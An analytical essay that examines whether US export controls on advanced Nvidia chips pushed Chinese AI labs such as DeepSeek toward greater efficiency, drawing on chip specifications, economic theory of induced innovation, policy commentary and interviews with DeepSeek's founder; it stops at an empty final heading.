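# Did US chip restrictions make Chinese AI more efficient? DeepSeek and the evidence

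## The chip restrictions and the claim about DeepSeek

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies need a licence to sell the most powerful chips there, and for most of this period the government refused applications by default. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and R1, two AI models that came close to the best American ones. It reported training V3 with surprisingly little computing power. Many commentators concluded that the restrictions had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient. Whether that is right depends on what the chips do, which ones Chinese companies could still buy and when, and what "backfired" means.

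### Compute and efficiency

Compute is the computing power available to train, study and run AI models. A language model such as V3 consists of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to slightly improve the next prediction. The main operation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they do many such multiplications in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

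Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a modest size for a leading model today, would take one H100 about 32 years. Two thousand of them would take six days, but in practice the run would take two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives.

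Arithmetic speed is only part of what makes a chip useful, because chips also spend time waiting for data. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results over the interconnect, the links between them, and a slow interconnect leaves fast chips idle. Each chip must also fetch numbers from its own memory. Memory speed matters most in inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, because the chip has to reread much of the model for every few letters of text it produces. Memory has become a tighter bottleneck over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took well over three years to double.

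Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a model gets from a given amount of compute. Better model designs and training methods raise it without new hardware, and it has risen quickly everywhere. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency triples each year while computing resources grow 4.6-fold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and on those figures it grows almost 14-fold a year.

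### The rules and the chips, 2022 to 2026

The US first restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best chips, in August 2022, according to Nvidia's August 2026 quarterly filing. General rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules cover chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. According to the announcement, the chip limits took effect on 21 October.

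Under those limits, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds together. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 reached both, with a score of 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations per second) and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It could therefore be sold without a licence if only its interconnect was slowed.

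Within months, Nvidia had a chip it could legally sell in China. American officials had assumed that any new design for China would take years and that Chinese buyers would fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that can switch off defective parts. Industry sources told CSIS that the company made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their interconnect but left their processing power alone. The H800, a reduced H100, took some minor re-engineering. Its interconnect runs at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 900, but both chips perform 989 trillion operations per second for AI work. The H800 scores about 15,800 on the rule's own scale, more than three times the arithmetic threshold, but it was legal to sell because its interconnect was slow enough.

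Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) set out new rules, effective from 16 November. They dropped the test for interconnect speed and required a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old arithmetic threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly arithmetic speed per unit of chip area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the interconnect test. Those chips, the A800 and H800, now needed a licence. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the thresholds were a score of 4,800, or a score of 1,600 combined with a density of 5.92, with a lower tier of control starting at 2,400.

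In the year between the two rules, Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, though CSIS cautions that this figure includes chips with little use in AI. CSIS also cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling in this period because the legal chips were good enough.

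Nvidia announced its next chip for China, the H20, in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China*. This time the company cut computing speed, to about 148 trillion operations per second, 15% of the H100's, which gives the H20 a score of just under 2,400. The chip kept the full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second, and its memory is faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. That makes it a poor chip for training but a rather good one for inference.

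The H20 stayed legal until 9 April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, according to the company's results for that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The new requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so it targeted the features that the earlier rules had left intact. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had promised licences. Fortune (2025) reported this the next day as an approval. The licences came in August, but in its annual report of February 2026 Nvidia put its revenue from them at only about $60 million, compared with $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter of the halt. Nvidia said in its August 2026 filing that the Chinese government had restricted the purchases.

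The H200 followed the same course. It is an H100 with more and faster memory (4.8 terabytes per second) and no reduction in capability. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show, among other things, that its shipments to China are no more than half of what it ships to American customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change would narrow the performance gap between controlled and freely sold chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.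 That is a large concession on paper, but the first licences did not come until February 2026, Beijing again restricted purchases, and by Nvidia's account H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. The US has since tightened its restrictions again with a rule on remote use of chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

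The table gives Nvidia's specifications for each chip, with arithmetic speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | What Nvidia cut | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 | Nothing | Restricted since August 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 | Interconnect | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
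| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 | Nothing | Never legally available |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 | Interconnect | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | Arithmetic speed | Legal until April 2025; licences from August 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 | Nothing | Licences from February 2026 |

"Scarcity" thus meant different things at different times. Until late 2023 a Chinese lab could legally buy chips that calculated as fast as those available to American labs but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. After that it could legally add only chips that calculated slowly, and from April 2025 hardly any Nvidia data-centre chips. Since August 2025 part of the shortage has been Beijing's choice, which makes it harder to credit or blame American policy for what Chinese labs have done since.

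### DeepSeek and the reaction to V3 and R1

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who cofounded High-Flyer in 2015, runs DeepSeek. High-Flyer's ownership matters in two ways to the question of whether the chip restrictions made DeepSeek more efficient.

High-Flyer had a large stock of chips before the US restrictions began in October 2022. CSIS cites Financial Times reporting that by mid-2022 the fund owned more than 10,000 A100s and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many. The fund was also used to pursuing efficiency for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. High-frequency trading firms compete over billionths of a second and spend heavily on unorthodox ways to make their computers faster, and American AI labs told CSIS that they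 recruit engineers from the same industry.

The number of chips DeepSeek had later is disputed. The company reported training V3 on H800s. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had 10,000 A100s and about 50,000 newer chips, including 10,000 H100s that no one could legally have sold them. CSIS finds DeepSeek's account of V3's training credible because many of the model's design choices make sense mainly for chips with a slow interconnect. It adds that this does not show what other chips were in the data centre.

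DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and estimated in its paper on the model that the training run cost under $6 million. R1, released on 20 January 2025, builds on V3 and works through a problem in writing before it answers. CSIS rated DeepSeek's models as broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Some commentators suspected a propaganda exercise, but university researchers in the United States soon reproduced some of the results.

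### One claim or three

The popular interpretation appeared within days. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary of 29 January, expressed it as "Scarcity fosters innovation". On this view, American engineers with abundant chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers could not rely on buying more chips to build a good model and had to find methods that needed fewer. The controls may therefore be accelerating the Chinese AI development they were meant to impede.

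That argument contains at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The redirection claim is that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers worked on. One test is to compare research topics in China and elsewhere before and after the rules. In a similar comparison, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that China's relative research emphasis on areas such as model compression and cheaper inference rose after the 2022 controls. The timing fits the claim but doesn't show that the controls caused the shift. ChatGPT came out weeks after the October 2022 rules and gave researchers everywhere a reason to want cheaper language models, and Chinese firms may have had other reasons, such as smaller budgets.

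The stronger, extra-efficiency claim is that Chinese labs got more capability out of each unit of compute than they would have by keeping up with the general trend. A low training bill is weak evidence for this, because if efficiency triples every year, a lab that matches an 18-month-old model should need only about a fifth of the original compute, with or without export controls. CSIS judged that DeepSeek's gains were in line with the existing trend, and that the surprise was that they came from China. It also disputes part of Brookings's contrast with "computing-rich" American engineers, arguing that some of DeepSeek's innovations were new but that American firms had already found others and kept them secret.

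The net-strength claim is that the restrictions left the Chinese frontier effort (the attempt to build the most capable models) stronger overall than it would otherwise have been. This claim matters most for policy. It doesn't follow from the other two, though commentators often treat it as if it does. It compares China under the restrictions with a China that could buy chips freely, so the lost compute counts as well as the gained efficiency. Suppose the restrictions halve a lab's compute and lead it to make its methods 50% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. Both of the weaker claims are then true, but the lab's effective compute is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it would have been. To break even, the lab would have to double its efficiency if it had half the chips, or quadruple it if it had a quarter, beyond the progress it would have made anyway.

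Unlike chips, efficient methods also spread through publication. DeepSeek published its methods, and CSIS found American firms already adapting them. If both sides use a method that doubles what a lab gets from each chip, the side with more chips keeps its proportional lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, has argued that companies put such gains entirely into training smarter models, a view that CSIS quotes with approval. Finding efficient methods also takes compute, because researchers have to try many ideas that fail, so a chip shortage could slow the research it encourages.

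The restrictions could still make Chinese AI stronger on net, for reasons that have little to do with DeepSeek's algorithms. If they push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips, they may speed up the growth of a domestic industry that eventually supplies more compute than imports would have. Brookings expects China to combine its own advanced chips with its efficient methods one day, and Nvidia tells its investors that its exclusion from China has already helped its competitors. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that argument. Because the argument is about chip supply, evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3 cannot settle it.

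## Theory: why scarce compute might or might not raise efficiency

Economists call it induced innovation when an input becomes scarce or expensive and inventors respond by trying to use less of it. They have disagreed for decades about when this happens and whether it leaves anyone better off, and most of their arguments also apply to chips.

### Induced innovation

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Daron Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) traces this idea through economic history. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the 19th century because American workers were scarce. Robert Allen has explained the Industrial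 Revolution similarly. The spinning jenny saved labour, so it spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where they were low.

But scarcity also shrinks the market for an invention. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes a price effect from a market size effect. The price effect draws inventors towards scarce inputs, because saving an expensive input is worth more. The market size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because the invention can improve more units. Cutting 10% off a $6 million training run saves $600,000, while cutting 10% off a $1 billion compute budget saves $100 million.

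In the 2010 paper, Acemoglu proved that labour scarcity encourages technological advances if technology is "strongly labor saving" and discourages them if it is "strongly labor complementary". Technology is strongly labour saving if improving it reduces how much one more worker adds to output, and strongly labour complementary if improving it increases that amount. Machines that take over workers' tasks tend to be labour saving. In most standard models of economic growth, however, better technology makes each extra worker more useful, so scarcity slows progress. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a better algorithm makes an extra chip more or less valuable.

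Acemoglu also warned against confusing the direction of research with its progress. A change in the supply of an input always changes the direction of technology, but that implies almost nothing about whether technology advances. So even if the 2022 controls caused the shift in Chinese research topics that Jin and colleagues found, Chinese efficiency could have improved faster, slower or at the same rate as before.

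### Why no one had done it before

Suppose a lab loses access to chips, invents a more efficient method and ends up better off. It could have done even better by using that method while it still had the chips. Either it overlooked the method, or the method required something the lab preferred to use elsewhere, such as its best engineers' time.

Acemoglu makes the same objection with Habakkuk's example. Competitive British firms would have installed American machinery if it would have raised output in Britain too. If it would have lowered output there, it was an adaptation to expensive labour, not an advance. Similarly, code that works around a slow interconnect may be ingenious but of little use to a lab with a fast one.

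The best-known reply comes from environmental economics. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that strict but well-designed pollution rules can trigger "innovation offsets" that recover some of the cost of complying, or even exceed it. In their view, firms miss many profitable improvements, contrary to a common assumption in economics, because managers have limited attention and poor information. In one American government programme, firms agreed to examine their electricity use. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had made none of them before joining. When new rules forced the electronics company Raytheon to stop cleaning circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals, its scientists first thought the task impossible, but they then found a reusable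 cleaner that cut costs and improved the product.

These are selected cases, and the broader evidence is less encouraging. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which regulation spurs some innovation, from a strong version, in which the innovation more than offsets the cost of the regulation. The weak version has decent support. One study the paper reviews found no significant link between the cost of pollution control and the total number of patents, while several others found more patents for environmental technology specifically. Regulation seems to have redirected invention without clearly increasing it overall.

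On the strong version, Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialized countries. The survey found that regulation led to innovation, which improved business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the regulation. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) had already called such offsets minuscule in *Tightening Environmental Standards*. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they compared offsets of under $2 billion with the $102 billion that the United States spent on pollution control in 1992.

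A full offset should be even harder to achieve under export controls, because they limit the main input rather than an unwanted by-product, as pollution rules do. Porter and van der Linde also made their claim only for rules designed to encourage innovation, and the US government wrote the chip rules to slow Chinese companies down.

A better argument that the controls backfired doesn't assume that anyone overlooked anything. Ambec and colleagues describe models in which competitors capture part of the return on each firm's research, so every firm does too little. A rule that pushes all of them to do more can leave them all better off. Chinese labs fit these models fairly well, since the controls restrict all of them at once and many of them publish their methods.

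### The size of the lead that a poor lab needs

A lab with a twentieth of a rival's chips needs methods 20 times as efficient to match the rival's effective compute. Gaps this large exist. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so at least one of the two must have spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did.

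If efficiency triples every year for both labs, a lab with a 20-fold efficiency advantage is about 2.7 years ahead of its rival, because 3 to the power of 2.7 is roughly 20. In general, the lead in years needed to offset a compute gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement, so faster progress shortens the lead a lab needs. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly improvement was about fourfold.

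| Rival's compute advantage | Lead needed if efficiency triples yearly | Lead needed if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 8-fold | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 20-fold | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |

The poor lab also has to keep this lead while the rival goes on improving, and it loses the lead once the rival copies its methods. When efficiency improves threefold a year, the poor lab's advantage never exceeds about 1.7-fold if the rival needs six months to adopt what it publishes. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately would need a training run of perhaps three months to benefit from it, but that is far less than two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that most advances in one of the two countries soon reach the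 other.

The chip restrictions are most likely to backfire if Chinese labs learn from one another. Secrecy would protect the lead, but it would also prevent that learning.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, is different because it mostly helps the lab that is behind. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. A leading lab can limit this effect by keeping its strongest models private. A lab that catches up through distillation has benefited from its rival's compute and has not necessarily found better algorithms.

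The multiplication also assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, but Epoch AI notes that some methods do not. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives larger savings as training compute grows, so it favours labs with more chips.

### Who gains most from efficiency

To apply Acemoglu's condition here, let V be the value of a model to the lab that builds it, and let V depend on effective compute E, which equals compute C times efficiency A. As A increases, the value of an extra unit of compute changes at the rate V′(E) + E × V″(E), where V′ is the slope of the value curve and V″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Scarcity encourages research on efficiency if this sum is negative and discourages it if the sum is positive. The sum is zero when value rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that every doubling adds the same value.

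If one lab has 100 units of compute and another has 5, a technique that doubles efficiency gives them the equivalent of 200 and 10. If all doublings are worth the same, both labs have the same incentive to look for the technique. If customers are satisfied once a model is good enough, going from 5 to 10 is worth more, and the lab with less compute has the stronger incentive. If the biggest rewards go to the most capable models, going from 100 to 200 is worth more, and scarcity weakens the incentive.

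In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of capability. But he says one such step may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD, and that companies keep spending because the most capable models are so valuable. A company that wants to sell a cheap, adequate chatbot has less reason to keep spending. Whether scarcity gives a lab more reason to pursue efficiency therefore depends partly on what it is trying to build.

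This calculation assumes that efficiency research is equally easy for every lab, but a lab with few chips has more trouble running the experiments, especially the large ones that test whether a method still works at scale. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on them than on their final training runs.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a lab with few chips has reason to try risky, unusual methods that might save a lot of compute, while a lab with huge training runs loses more when such a method fails and may stick to proven ones. It still expects labs with more compute to innovate faster, noting that modern language models, scaling laws (the regular relationship between compute and performance) and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. That record suggests that compute helps, but those companies also had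 more money and could hire whomever they wanted, so it does not isolate the effect of compute.

Scarce compute may also change a lab's goals. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese labs might choose a different balance between capability and low cost. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese industry as more focused than American industry on efficiency, adoption and AI in the physical world, and attributes this to limited compute, limited capital and government priorities. A lab that moves in this direction may well offer the best low-priced model. That would be a useful achievement, but it would not bring the lab closer to building the most capable model.

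### The policy argument of 2025

Brookings argued that, because scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient, the United States should try to stay ahead of China by investing at home, since hindering a rival can backfire. Within about a week, Amodei, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) all accepted that DeepSeek's methods were good but rejected Brookings's conclusion.

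Part of their case is that the controls did not cause the efficiency. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds what he calls compute multipliers, usually of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold. Like CSIS, he saw nothing in V3 beyond the general trend. He put it about twofold behind the best American models, so with a fourfold improvement each year, it would normally have cost an eighth as much to train as those models had a year earlier. RAND adds that American companies also optimize within fixed budgets, which is why they release small models alongside large ones.

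Amodei goes further and denies that DeepSeek was meaningfully short of chips. Using the disputed estimate that it had 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, he guessed that its supply was within a factor of two or three of the major American labs'. He concluded that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. If he is right that DeepSeek was barely constrained, Brookings can't use it as its main example, and his own side can't use it to show the effects of severe scarcity.

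The other part of the case is that efficiency makes compute more valuable. The Foundation for American Innovation argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times farther on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. This is true only if people respond by driving far more. If they drove the same distance as before, they would need a tenth of the petrol. The analogy fits AI if, as Amodei claims, labs spend all their savings on smarter models.

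The analogy has another consequence that is missing from all three replies. In Acemoglu's theorem, the condition under which efficiency makes an extra chip more valuable is also the condition under which scarcity weakens the incentive to improve efficiency. So anyone who accepts the oil argument also has a reason to doubt that shortages speed up efficiency research. Conversely, the backfire argument is strongest for labs that would stop buying chips once their models were good enough, and those are not the labs that most worry American policymakers.

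The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that necessity forced DeepSeek to search for tricks, while abundant hardware let American researchers work on other problems. That is close to accepting that scarcity redirected research. The foundation then asks whether Meta or OpenAI would be better off giving up more than 90% of their compute, and assumes that no one thinks so. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls made China stronger overall. RAND argues similarly that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would be ahead. That argument is less convincing because startups lack many other things besides chips.

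All three expected the controls to matter more with time. The Foundation for American Innovation said the controls took full effect in October 2023 and noted that a new chip generation takes two or three years to reach users. A fixed performance limit therefore excludes more of the market each year. Amodei argued that controls could never keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but that the most powerful models would need millions, which would be hard to smuggle. On this view, the controls still serve their purpose even though DeepSeek succeeded with a modest number of chips.

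Amodei has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his company competes with DeepSeek and benefits from controls that limit a rival's access to chips, whatever his motives. He writes that the controls are not a way to avoid competition. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell the chips.

### The comparison with Toyota

The backfire argument returned in 2026 with a better historical parallel. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who write the newsletter Exponential View, joined a group that visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organizations. *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of their essay, suggests in its title that Chinese AI may be repeating Toyota's victory over Detroit. Toyota had little capital and steel was expensive, so it learned to avoid waste and ended up making better cars at costs American carmakers could not match. The translators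 liken Azhar and Petrovic's view of the controls to that of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

Azhar and Petrovic describe a process close to the spillover models in environmental economics. Chinese labs compete fiercely but publish their research, and each builds on what has worked for the others. A memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced in May 2024 reached models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group within about a year, by their account. They estimate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as the original scaling laws predict. They also estimate that the United States has about eight times as much deployable compute as China.

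Even on these figures, the higher efficiency does not make up for the missing chips. An eighth of the compute at four to seven times the efficiency gives 50% to 88% of the American level, assuming American labs do no better than the scaling laws predict. They surely do better, because the prediction holds training efficiency constant. If efficiency triples each year, a lab that kept up with the field would become nine times as efficient in two years.

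The essay also contains evidence for other explanations. Chinese AI startups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285 billion for American ones. With so much less money, they would have had to economize on compute even if they could have bought any chip. American labs are also less comfortable than Detroit was in the story, since Huxiu reports that Microsoft and Anthropic have both said a lack of compute cost them revenue.

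The parallel is weakest in how the scarce input affects the quality of the product. A carmaker needs a certain amount of steel for each car, and using twice as much would not make the car better, so saving steel is pure gain. A lab that halves the compute needed for a given model can use the savings to train a better one, and a rival with 20 times the chips can do the same on a larger scale.

Toyota also benefited from its rivals' slowness. Porter and van der Linde cite Japanese quality management as a profitable opportunity that Western firms missed for decades, until Japanese competitors had devastated them. DeepSeek's rivals, by contrast, could read its methods in a published paper.

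## Testimony: what DeepSeek's founder and other Chinese lab leaders say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public. But two long interviews, from 2023 and 2024, and the leaked transcript of a 2026 investor meeting cover why he bought chips, why DeepSeek worked on efficiency and how the chip shortage hurts the company. Some of what he says supports the argument that the restrictions backfired, mainly his comments on redirected research and Chinese chips. But he also says the shortage has made DeepSeek weaker.

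### 2023: buying chips out of curiosity

In May 2023 Liang told Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that High-Flyer began with one card, had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019, and later reached 10,000. He said trading alone would have needed only a few, but he wanted to find out what AI could do. He said GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had made it clear that this would take a lot of compute.

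The interview took place seven months after the first controls, but Liang did not mention them. DeepSeek could still legally buy the H800 at the time. His view of thrift was close to the opposite of "scarcity fosters innovation". He said innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful, and that cost and efficiency are critical "when you're poor" or in an industry that doesn't depend on innovation. His example was OpenAI, which had spent a lot of money before its breakthrough. He also said that a company can copy an existing model cheaply in a few training runs, while research takes many experiments and comparisons, and therefore more compute.

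Liang already wanted AI to be cheap, and he later gave this as a reason for DeepSeek's efficiency. He told Yu he hoped even a small app could use large models at low cost, but he did not connect this with a shortage of chips.

### July 2024: a fourfold gap

By the second interview, DeepSeek could no longer legally buy H800s. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, the interviewer asks whether the company plans to raise money. Liang answers that money has never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

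The interviewer also asked why DeepSeek had designed its own model architecture, the basic layout of the network, when most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama models. Liang thought copying was reasonable for companies that wanted to launch products quickly. But he said DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, so it had to find new architectures that gave stronger models "with limited resources". Limited resources are part of that explanation, but the companies that copied Llama faced the same export controls, and Liang's account attributes the difference to DeepSeek's goal. He traced DeepSeek's best-known design, a way of saving memory, to one young researcher's personal interest.

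Liang then estimated that the best Chinese models needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. Weaker architecture and training methods doubled the compute they needed. They also learned less from their data, so they needed about twice as much of it, which doubled the compute again. A Chinese lab with as many chips as an American one would therefore have had about a quarter of its effective compute. If efficiency triples every year, that gap is about 15 months of progress.

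Twenty-one months after the controls began, Liang, the best-informed witness for the backfire argument, put China well behind on efficiency. The gap could have been wider in 2022, and Liang said DeepSeek was trying to close it. He hedged both factors because foreign labs publish little, and he did not say whether "China's best" included V2, the model DeepSeek had released two months earlier. But by his figures, the labs with plenty of chips were also more efficient. Llama is a partial exception, since he put its architecture two generations behind the best even though Meta had plenty of chips.

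He also told the interviewer that V2 was "quite ordinary" by American standards, and that it surprised people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made it. CSIS later came to much the same view of V3.

Liang's remark in the interview that "more investments do not equal more innovation" fits the backfire argument better, but he was talking about organization. He said Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organize talented people to innovate.

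### The leaked meeting of May 2026

In May 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time. It took in more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang also spoke to investors online for almost four hours, and a transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July.

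The transcript is probably genuine. Li Lei and Wen Menghua (李蕾 and 温梦华, 2026) report in the National Business Daily article *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. DeepSeek had not answered their questions by publication. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), whose parent company had put 10 billion yuan into the funding round, obtained a record of the meeting and published 118 of Liang's remarks in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. Another collection, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), draws on several sources and contains the same explanations of efficiency, but it may not be independent because it came out as the transcript was starting to circulate. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which he would be unlikely to do if the transcript were forged.

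The details in this transcript are less reliable than the arguments Liang makes repeatedly. Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) with a warning that speech recognition had produced it, that AI had tidied it up and that names and numbers might be wrong. Huxiu had no access to the recording. The text contains at least one obvious error, where Liang talks about training a model "as large as AI", presumably a misheard company name.

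Liang's main argument was that DeepSeek lacked compute. According to Zhang, he attributed every difference with the United States, in talent and applications as well as models, to this shortage. He thought Chinese researchers were as gifted as American ones but had less experience because they could run fewer experiments. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

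He also told the investors he believed that the largest Chinese models used tens of billions of their adjustable numbers on each piece of text, while the largest in the world used about 800 billion. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting those needed for research. Li and Wen quote him as saying that even the full 50 billion yuan would not pay for it.

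DeepSeek's founder said the company chose the size of its models based on what its chips could handle. He believed that larger models worked better and that only a lack of compute stopped DeepSeek from building them. He said that people in Silicon Valley who thought scaling had reached its limit were describing only Silicon Valley, and that Chinese labs had never come close to that limit. This is strong testimony against the claim that the restrictions made the Chinese frontier effort stronger, because it comes from the head of the company that inspired the claim.

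Liang made a partial exception for early research. In the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, he called it a "lucky dip" that anyone can try, because it takes ideas and very few chips. But he said that tuning models, releasing them and running efficiency experiments did take resources. If so, a chip shortage doesn't stop researchers from thinking of more efficient methods, but it does make those methods harder to test.

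Liang had a reason to tell investors that DeepSeek had all the talent it needed and lacked only chips, since money can buy chips. By July the company was raising a second funding round and planning a stock-market listing for 2027, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (Lin Sinan 林司楠, 2026). But some of what he said was unlikely to attract investors, such as his admission that DeepSeek could not afford the largest models. He even said, as ChinaTalk points out, that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant chips". The host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures, including the number of chips, so Liang's complaint about compute was unlikely to be meant for US officials.

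Liang gave two causes for the compute gap: Chinese companies could not buy enough chips, and they invested less capital than American ones. In 2024 he had said that money had never been the problem, but DeepSeek's ambitions had since become much more expensive. The two causes also overlap, because the restrictions reduce what DeepSeek's money can buy as well as blocking some purchases outright. Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), quotes him as saying that it would be ideal to spend the whole funding round within six months, as long as prices were reasonable. He doubted that he could, because chips were hard to find and expensive.

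### How far behind, and with how much compute

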